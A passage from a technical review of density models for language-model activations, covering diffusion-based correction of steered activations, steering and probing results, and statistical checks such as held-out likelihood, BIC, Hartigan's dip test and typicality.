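The main use of the GLP is to repair activations after steering. Adding a large steering vector often makes a language model write repetitive or garbled text. A common explanation is that the edited activation lies where the density is very low, so the later layers have never learned to process it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes this explanation, and *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) offers some evidence for it. In its experiments, moving activations along a straight line took the model's predictions far from the distributions they were meant to match, while moving them along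 a curve fitted to real activations kept the predictions much closer.

Luo and colleagues add the steering vector, mix the result with noise up to a chosen level t₀, and run the GLP's flow back to t = 0. They set t₀ to 0.5 and use 20 steps. Image editors use the same procedure to turn a rough sketch into a realistic picture. The GLP needs neither a curve nor a target region such as the centroids of a mixture of factor analysers.

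Suppose steering has moved an activation to 3, midway between the neuron's modes at 1 and 5. The added noise pushes it slightly above or below 3, and an accurate flow then carries it out of this low-density region. A flow in one dimension preserves the order of points, so one can calculate where the activation ends. It ends at about 5.0 for a noise value of 1, about 4.35 for 0.5, and about 1.0 for −1. The corrected activation is typical, but which mode it reaches depends on the random noise.

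Whether the correction preserves the intended edit depends on the steering direction. If the activations were Gaussian, the correction would multiply a shift along a principal direction with variance λ by

(1 − t₀)·√λ / √((1 − t₀)²λ + t₀²)

and add some random variation.

| Variance along the direction | Share of the shift kept, t₀ = 0.5 | Share kept, t₀ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 95% | 79% |
| 1 | 71% | 39% |
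| 0.01 | 10% | 4% |

The correction therefore keeps most of a shift along directions in which activations vary a lot, and removes most of a shift along directions in which they hardly vary. A single Gaussian could do this too, but it could not move the example neuron's activation out of its low-density valley.

### Steering results

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on three kinds of steering vector: decoder directions for 500 autoencoder features, "persona vectors" that make the model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate, and the difference between the average activations of positive and negative texts. A language model rated the outputs for fluency and for how strongly they expressed the concept. In all three settings, outputs produced with the correction expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency.

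The improvement was greatest when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation. In one example, the model continued a sentence that began with a government announcement. Without the correction, it wrote about plans to build a new "1,000,000,000" followed by more zeros. With the correction and a stronger steering vector, it wrote about a 1,000-kilometre railway line. Corrected text can still be poor. The paper's examples of the evil persona score only 34 out of 100 for fluency with either method.

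Steering also worked better with larger GLPs, which had lower loss. Luo and colleagues measured this trend with only 100 short continuations per GLP. A larger test of sentiment steering, with 1,000 prompts and a separate classifier instead of the language-model judge, confirmed that the correction helps.

The steering results are the strongest evidence that a GLP has learned which activations are typical. The steered activations are often unlike anything in the training data, and the language model produces better text after the GLP changes them. The reinsertion test is weaker evidence because it starts from real activations, and the Fréchet distance is weaker still. But none of the steering experiments tested a correction based on a single Gaussian, so they don't show that the detailed shape of the learned density caused the improvement.

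### A test on protein models

In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) trained GLPs on activations from ESM-2, which processes sequences of amino acids instead of words. They used 100 to 500 million activations from versions of ESM-2 with 8 million and 650 million parameters. Their GLPs had Fréchet distances of 2.4 to 4.5 times the floor. The loss again fell smoothly with compute but more slowly, with an exponent of 0.056 instead of 0.169. They caution that their range of compute was too narrow to estimate the loss's floor, so the two exponents are hard to compare.

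In the smaller ESM-2, they steered three properties of proteins up and down: hydrophobicity (how strongly a protein repels water), electric charge and instability. The edits changed the direction of each activation vector but not its length. At a moderate steering strength, the difference in hydrophobicity between steering up and steering down was 1.58 with the correction and 0.08 without it.

The correction also made proteins more hydrophobic without any steering. With neither steering nor the correction, repeatedly masking and resampling parts of a protein moved hydrophobicity towards the middle, by +0.35 for proteins that started low and −0.28 for those that started high. Adding the correction changed these shifts to +1.15 and +0.54, because moving activations towards high density moves them towards whatever is common in the training data. A researcher who tested steering in only one direction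 could mistake this increase for an effect of the steering vector.

Hinjos and Urcelay used the GLP's loss on an activation to measure how typical it was. The strongest steering raised this loss from 0.87 to 1.74, and one correction lowered it to 0.94. This test favours the correction, because the same GLP produced the correction and computed the loss. The improvement also didn't last. After 30 rounds of resampling a tenth of the protein, they fed the finished sequences back into ESM-2, and the activations were no more typical with the correction than without it.

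The finished proteins were also less likely to fold into a stable structure, but the correction did not cause this. Thirty rounds rewrite about 96% of a protein at least once, and this rewriting lowered the predicted fold quality even without steering.

### Concepts in single units

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a single hidden unit of the GLP, which they called a "meta-neuron", is enough to recognise a concept. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays baseball, they shortlisted 512 units, chose the best one on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. They also trained probes on all units together.

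| Units | One unit, 1B | One unit, 8B | All units, 1B | All units, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLP meta-neurons | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Llama's MLP neurons | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Residual-stream coordinates | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The GLP has a large lead over autoencoders, at 0.14 and 0.11, but it leads Llama's own MLP neurons, a stronger baseline, by only 0.05. With all units available, the GLP has no advantage over the raw activations, so it concentrates information in single units without adding any.

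The GLPs also have more units to choose from, with 24 times as many as the smaller Llama has MLP neurons and 7 times as many as the larger one has. Luo and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the larger Llama's autoencoder has more units than its GLP and still scores lower.

Hinjos and Urcelay reached a similar conclusion in the protein study. On 110 biological concepts, the best meta-neuron averaged an AUC of 0.903 in the smaller ESM-2 and 0.932 in the larger one, compared with 0.845 and 0.872 for the best autoencoder feature. When they combined up to 20 autoencoder features, the combination matched the meta-neuron on 94 of the 104 concepts where it had outscored the best single feature in the smaller model, and on 101 of 105 in the larger one.

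These probes test the features a GLP learns during training rather than the density it represents. Their scores rose as the diffusion loss fell, but a network can learn useful features while getting the density wrong.

### Flows that take instructions

Users can't specify what a GLP generates, so the steering vector has to come from elsewhere. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) trained a flow that also takes a description in words, such as "Be helpful". The training data came from running about 270,000 labelled examples through three language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. To edit an activation, *UniSteer* runs the flow partway towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then back under a description of the desired one. This reversible path replaces the random noise used in the GLP's correction. On tests of personality traits, *UniSteer* produced the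 target trait more strongly than the other steering methods in all three models.

The paper also uses the flow to classify activations. For each candidate label, it runs an activation towards noise and back under that label, then chooses the label with the smallest reconstruction error. If the flow were computed exactly, the activation would return to its starting point and the error would be zero for every label. The score therefore measures the numerical error from taking finite steps. That error may differ usefully between labels, but it is not a likelihood. Integrating the trace would give a density for each label, which Bayes' rule could turn into a probability, as in the Gaussian probe.

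## Statistical checks on a fitted density

### Held-out log-likelihood

Held-out log-likelihood compares a single Gaussian, a mixture and a diffusion model on one scale, if each provides a density. The researcher fits every model to one part of the activations and averages log p(x) over the rest. Apart from sampling error, this average equals the negative entropy of the true distribution minus the relative entropy between that distribution and the model. The entropy is the same for all models, so a higher average means a closer fit. For the neuron with equal modes at 1 and 5, the average log-likelihood is −2.05 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per activation under the true density and −2.22 under the best single Gaussian.

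These values depend on the units of the activations. Multiplying each of d coordinates by 10 spreads the same probability over a volume 10ᵈ times as large, so

log p(10x) = log p(x) − d · ln 10.

For 4,096 coordinates, the shift is about 9,400 nats, so a model of raw activations and a model of normalised ones can score thousands of nats apart while describing the same distribution.

Exact zeros also make the comparison unreliable. If a component has collapsed onto a ReLU neuron's zeros, holding out data won't reveal it, because the held-out activations also include exact zeros.

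An average score is also insensitive to errors on rare inputs. If a model's density is 100 times too low on one token in 10,000, its average score drops by only ln(100)/10,000 ≈ 0.00046 nats.

### Splitting by document

*Priors in Time* (2025) reports that language-model activations correlate strongly with recent context. If a researcher randomly splits tokens into training and held-out sets, nearly every held-out token has neighbours from its own document in the training set. A kernel estimate with a small bandwidth, or a mixture with thousands of narrow components, can then score well on the held-out set by memorising documents.

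Ecologists have the same problem with measurements from neighbouring sites. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, show that random splits of such data underestimate the error and favour models that are too complex. They recommend holding out whole blocks. For text, the natural block is a document, or a group of documents that share copied text. Holding out blocks can cause a different error if it removes a whole kind of input from the training data. If all the Japanese text comes from one held-out website, the test measures how the model extrapolates to Japanese.

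Dependence also reduces the amount of information in a sample. For groups of m observations, the variance of an estimated proportion grows by a factor called the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ.

For the share of activations below a cutoff, ρ is the correlation between two tokens from the same document in whether their activations fall below it. With 500 tokens per document and ρ = 0.05, the design effect D = 1 + (500 − 1)ρ is about 26, so a million tokens estimate the share about as precisely as 38,500 independent ones would.

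The correlation ρ can change with the cutoff. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) studied a score that a language model assigns to sentences, sampling whole documents that contained about 1,000 sentences in total. The sample gave as much precision as about 217 independent sentences for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. A dataset of activations likewise has no single effective sample size, so a fitted curve can be more precise in some parts than in others.

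To compare two models, let δᵢ be the difference between their log densities at token i, and δ̄ its average over n held-out tokens. A standard error that allows for dependence within documents is

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ over documents ( Σ over tokens i in the document (δᵢ − δ̄) )² ).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors of this kind for benchmark questions that come in groups. If one long document supplies most of a mixture's advantage, the clustered standard error will be large, whereas the usual formula would understate the uncertainty.

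### AIC and BIC

Two older criteria use all the data for fitting and subtract a penalty for complexity. With k free parameters and a maximum likelihood L, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are

AIC = 2k − 2·ln L

BIC = k·ln N − 2·ln L,

and the model with the lower value wins. AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data, while BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison of the models.

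Each extra component in a one-dimensional Gaussian mixture adds three parameters (a weight, a mean and a variance). It therefore lowers AIC if it raises the maximized log-likelihood, ln L, by more than 3, and lowers BIC if it raises ln L by more than (3/2)·ln N, where N is the number of activations. For 10,000 activations the BIC threshold is about 13.8 nats, so a gain of 8 nats lowers AIC but not BIC.

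| N | Total gain BIC requires | Gain per activation | Skewness that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.8 | 0.0014 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.7 | 0.00002 | 0.016 |
| 100,000,000 | 27.6 | 0.0000003 | 0.002 |

The last column assumes that the second component recovers all of the density's relative entropy from the closest Gaussian, which is about γ²/12 for a nearly Gaussian density with skewness γ. With 100 million activations, a skewness too small to see on a plot is enough to add a component, and so are slightly heavy tails.

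Surplus components in a fitted mixture are not modes of the density. One cause is correlation that the components can't represent. In a simulation from *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), the fitted mixture used four components with diagonal covariances to approximate one correlated Gaussian.

When tokens are dependent, both criteria favor complex models too strongly, because ln L counts each token as independent evidence. If 10,000 tokens carry only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, a gain of 100 nats should count as roughly 10, which is too small to justify the more complex model under BIC.

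The BIC penalty is also small for a whole layer. Each additional region in the Llama mixtures of factor analysers adds about 45,000 free parameters. With 100 million activations, the penalty for them would be about 415,000 nats, or 0.004 nats per activation. A log-likelihood improvement of one millionth of a nat per coordinate would nearly offset it.

Neither criterion's derivation strictly covers mixtures. Both derivations assume that the data determine every parameter, but if an extra component has weight zero, its mean and variance can take any value without changing the density. Evaluating the fit on held-out documents avoids this problem.

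### Quantile plots

A quantile plot shows where a fit fails. The researcher sorts the activations and plots each one against the value that the fitted density predicts for its rank. A perfect fit gives a straight diagonal line. Suppose the activations follow a logistic distribution with variance 1 and the fitted density is a standard Gaussian:

| Share of values below | Gaussian predicts | Logistic value |
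|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.53 |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 5.08 |

When activations have a heavier upper tail than the fitted density, the points on a quantile plot stay near the diagonal in the middle and rise steeply above it at the end. Quantile plots therefore show heavy tails clearly, while a threshold on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap can miss them. They show a small extra peak in the middle less clearly, because it bends the line only slightly.

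A plot for every coordinate of a layer would ignore how the coordinates vary together. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C, one can instead plot the squared Mahalanobis distance,

(x − μ)ᵀ · C⁻¹ · (x − μ),

which should follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. For 4,096 coordinates, this has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91. A much wider spread shows that the activations are not jointly Gaussian, even if every marginal density is.

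### The dip test for more than one mode

Hartigan's dip test checks for more than one peak without fitting a mixture. A distribution with one peak has a cumulative distribution function that curves upwards before the peak and downwards after it. The dip is the distance from the data's cumulative distribution F to the nearest function G of this shape:

Dip(F) = min over G of max over x |F(x) − G(x)|.

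The dip test compares the sample's dip with the dips of samples simulated from a uniform distribution, the single-peaked case that is hardest to tell from two peaks. Sorting the data takes most of the computing time, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a bandwidth.

The dip test's 5% critical value is about 0.47/√N for N independent activations. The neuron with modes at 1 and 5 has a dip of about 0.046, so roughly 100 activations are enough to detect its second mode. The mixture with modes at ±0.8 and a shallow valley has a dip of only 0.008, so detecting its second mode takes about 3,500.

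Detecting small groups takes far more data. A group containing a share w of the activations produces a dip of at most w/2, however far it lies from the rest. Detecting a group that makes up one token in 10,000 takes nearly 90 million independent activations.

A skewed distribution with one peak has a dip of zero, so slight skewness should not make the dip test reject a single mode, even in very large samples. *Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) warns that it does, but the paper's simulations show almost no false rejections for Gaussian samples, and its example of a misleading rejection contains a real, though tiny, second peak. Dependence between samples and rounding are likelier causes of false rejections in activation data. If a neuron's density is 0.3 between 1 and 2, the 128 values that bfloat16 allows there create steps of height 0.0023 in the distribution function F. These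 steps alone produce a dip of about 0.0012, which is significant from about 160,000 activations. Adding uniform noise as wide as the rounding step removes them.

Di Martino and colleagues handle large samples by averaging the dip test over random subsets, for example of 100 values. This would usually miss a group holding 2.5% of the activations, because such a group produces a dip of at most 0.0125, and the critical value for 100 values is about 0.047. They also standardise the dip by its mean and standard deviation under the uniform distribution. When there are two modes, the resulting score grows with √N, so it measures the strength of the evidence against a single mode. The unstandardised dip is a better measure of how separate the modes are.

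The dip test can't detect groups that share a single peak. Every one-dimensional projection of the X-shaped density of French and code has its only peak at zero. *A Multivariate Unimodality Test Harnessing the Dip Statistic of Mahalanobis Distances* (2023) extends the dip test to many dimensions, but the X also has only one peak in two dimensions, so even a perfect test for modes would not separate the French from the code.

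### Simulating from the fitted density

A posterior predictive check asks whether data simulated from the model resemble the real data. The steps are:

1. Draw parameters from the posterior distribution, or use the fitted values if the model has no posterior.
2. Simulate a dataset of the same size.
3. Compute a chosen statistic on the simulated data.
4. Repeat many times and see where the real data's statistic falls.

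The check should use a statistic that the fit doesn't match automatically. A Gaussian fitted to 1,000 activations of the two-mode neuron reproduces their mean and variance, so checking those wouldn't reveal a poor fit. Counting the activations between 2 and 4 would, because the Gaussian puts about 345 there, give or take 15, while the neuron produces about 157.

The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so it is a weak check. A stronger check for a layer is to train a classifier to distinguish real activations from simulated ones on held-out documents. If the classifier succeeds, the fitted density is wrong somewhere, and the examples it separates most easily show where. If it fails, the density may be right or the classifier may be too weak.

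### Stability of the components

A component that disappears when the random seed changes is a poor candidate for a unit of the network. To check for this, one can fit the density model twice with different seeds, assign the same held-out tokens to components under both fits, and measure how much each component's tokens overlap with those of its closest match in the other fit.

Refitting with a different seed tests whether a component depends on randomness in the optimisation. Resampling the documents tests whether the component comes from only a few texts, and changing the corpus tests whether it is specific to one kind of writing. A new corpus should change the components' weights, because some topics become more common, but a component tied to a stable concept should keep roughly the same mean and shape.

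Refitting on growing subsets of the data shows whether the number of components keeps rising with the sample size. Cai and colleagues saw it keep rising even when 99% of the data came from a mixture of Gaussians.

Finding the same component with every seed and every sample doesn't show that it is real, because a mixture can fit the same two components to a single skewed peak each time.

### Testing thousands of neurons

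If a researcher applies a 5% test to each of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, chance alone can produce about 205 false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.000012 per neuron, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%. Estimating such an extreme critical value by simulation takes millions of samples. Di Martino and colleagues simulated 20,000 samples for each sample size, of which on average only 0.24 would lie beyond the critical value.

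*Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) applies the dip test to every coordinate and also divides the threshold by the number of data points. With 10,000 activations per neuron, the threshold is about 10⁻⁹, so the test misses weaker second modes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most 0.05·i/4,096, and accepts the neurons with the i smallest p-values. On average, at most 5% of the accepted neurons are false discoveries. To accept 100 neurons, for example, the 100th smallest p-value must be at most about 0.0012. The 5% guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence, but neurons in a layer can depend on each other in other ways.

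Someone who looks through 1,000 histograms and tests only the one with the clearest valley has in effect run 1,000 tests. Choosing neurons on one set of documents and testing them on another avoids this problem.

### High density does not mean typical

In one dimension, values near the peak of a Gaussian are the commonest. In many dimensions, samples almost never fall near the peak. The probability of finding a standard Gaussian sample at distance r from the mean is proportional to

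r^(d−1) · e^(−r²/2).

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the probability that a sample lies near a given distance from the mean is proportional to the amount of space at that distance times the density there. The amount of space grows extremely fast with distance when d is large, while the density falls, and their product peaks at √(d − 1). With 4,096 coordinates, about 99.5% of samples lie between 62 and 66 standard deviations from the mean, although the log density at the mean is 2,048 nats higher than at distance 64.

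Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that a model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to data like its training set. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains pictures of house numbers. The average was 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over 3,072 dimensions, the average log density was therefore about 2,300 nats higher on SVHN. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same ordering. However, a flow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

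Their follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), attributes this to the difference between dense and typical regions. It proposes flagging a batch of inputs if their average −log p is too far above or below the model's entropy. It sets the threshold by resampling a validation set. The test detected several of the difficult cases, but its success varied greatly between models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that typicality had not yet worked for single inputs from general distributions.

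The simplest check on an edited activation is to rank its log density among those of held-out activations and treat both extremes as unusual. Steering an activation all the way to a region's centroid puts it at the region's highest density, where real activations hardly ever occur. An activation can also be unusual even if its log density is typical. Under a standard Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates, a vector with one coordinate at 64 and the rest at 0 has a typical log density, although that coordinate is 64 standard deviations from its mean.

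### Fit, meaning and use

None of these checks can show that a component is meaningful to people or that the network uses it, and each of those questions needs its own kind of test.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the density fit? | Held-out likelihood, quantile plots and simulated data |
| Do its parts mean something to people? | Blind labelling, with predictions on new text |
| Does the network use them? | Edits to activations, with matched controls |

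Whether a neuron has a clear meaning and whether it matters to the model can have different answers. For example, the French neuron in the largest Pythia model has a clear meaning, but removing it hardly changed the loss. Miller and Harrison point out that when clusters are only a convenient way to sort data, it makes no sense to ask how many there truly are, though they can still help in exploring the data.

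One test for a neuron with two modes is to replace its activation with another drawn from the same component. If the network uses only which mode the activation belongs to, its output should barely change. Replacing the activation with one from the other component should change the output in a way that fits the proposed meaning. The control is an equally large shift that stays on the original side of the valley between the modes. If it has a similar effect, the network responds to the size of the activation, not to the division between modes.

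### A procedure for one neuron

1. Record activations with their document labels, and set aside whole documents for testing.
2. Report the share of exact zeros, and model the remaining values separately.
3. Draw the histogram with several bin widths and a logarithmic vertical axis, and add a quantile plot against a Gaussian.
4. Run the dip test on one token per document, after adding noise as wide as the rounding step. Correct for every neuron examined, and report the dip as well as the p-value.
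5. Fit a Gaussian, a skewed or heavy-tailed curve with one peak, and mixtures. Compare them on the held-out documents, with standard errors clustered by document.
6. Simulate from the best model and compare a feature it was not fitted to, such as the share of values in the valley.
7. Repeat the fit with other seeds, documents and corpora.
8. Sample text from the whole activation range, and have raters label it without seeing the activations. Test the labels on new text.
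9. Edit the activation within and between components, and compare the effects with equally large control edits.

### A procedure for a layer

1. Split by document, and compute any normalisation from the training part only. Keep the scale factors, so that log densities can be converted to common units.
2. Fit a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix as a baseline.
3. Fit the more flexible models, and plot held-out log-likelihood against the number of components or the size of the network.
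4. Compare Mahalanobis distances or log densities with those the model predicts, and check individual coordinates for extreme values.
5. Train a classifier to tell simulated activations from real ones.
6. Refit with other seeds, sample sizes and corpora, and match components by the tokens they share.
7. Have raters label components without knowing which are real and which are random groups of nearby activations.
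8. Edit activations using the model, and compare the results with edits of the same size based on the single Gaussian and on random directions. Check that the edited activations are typical as well as dense.
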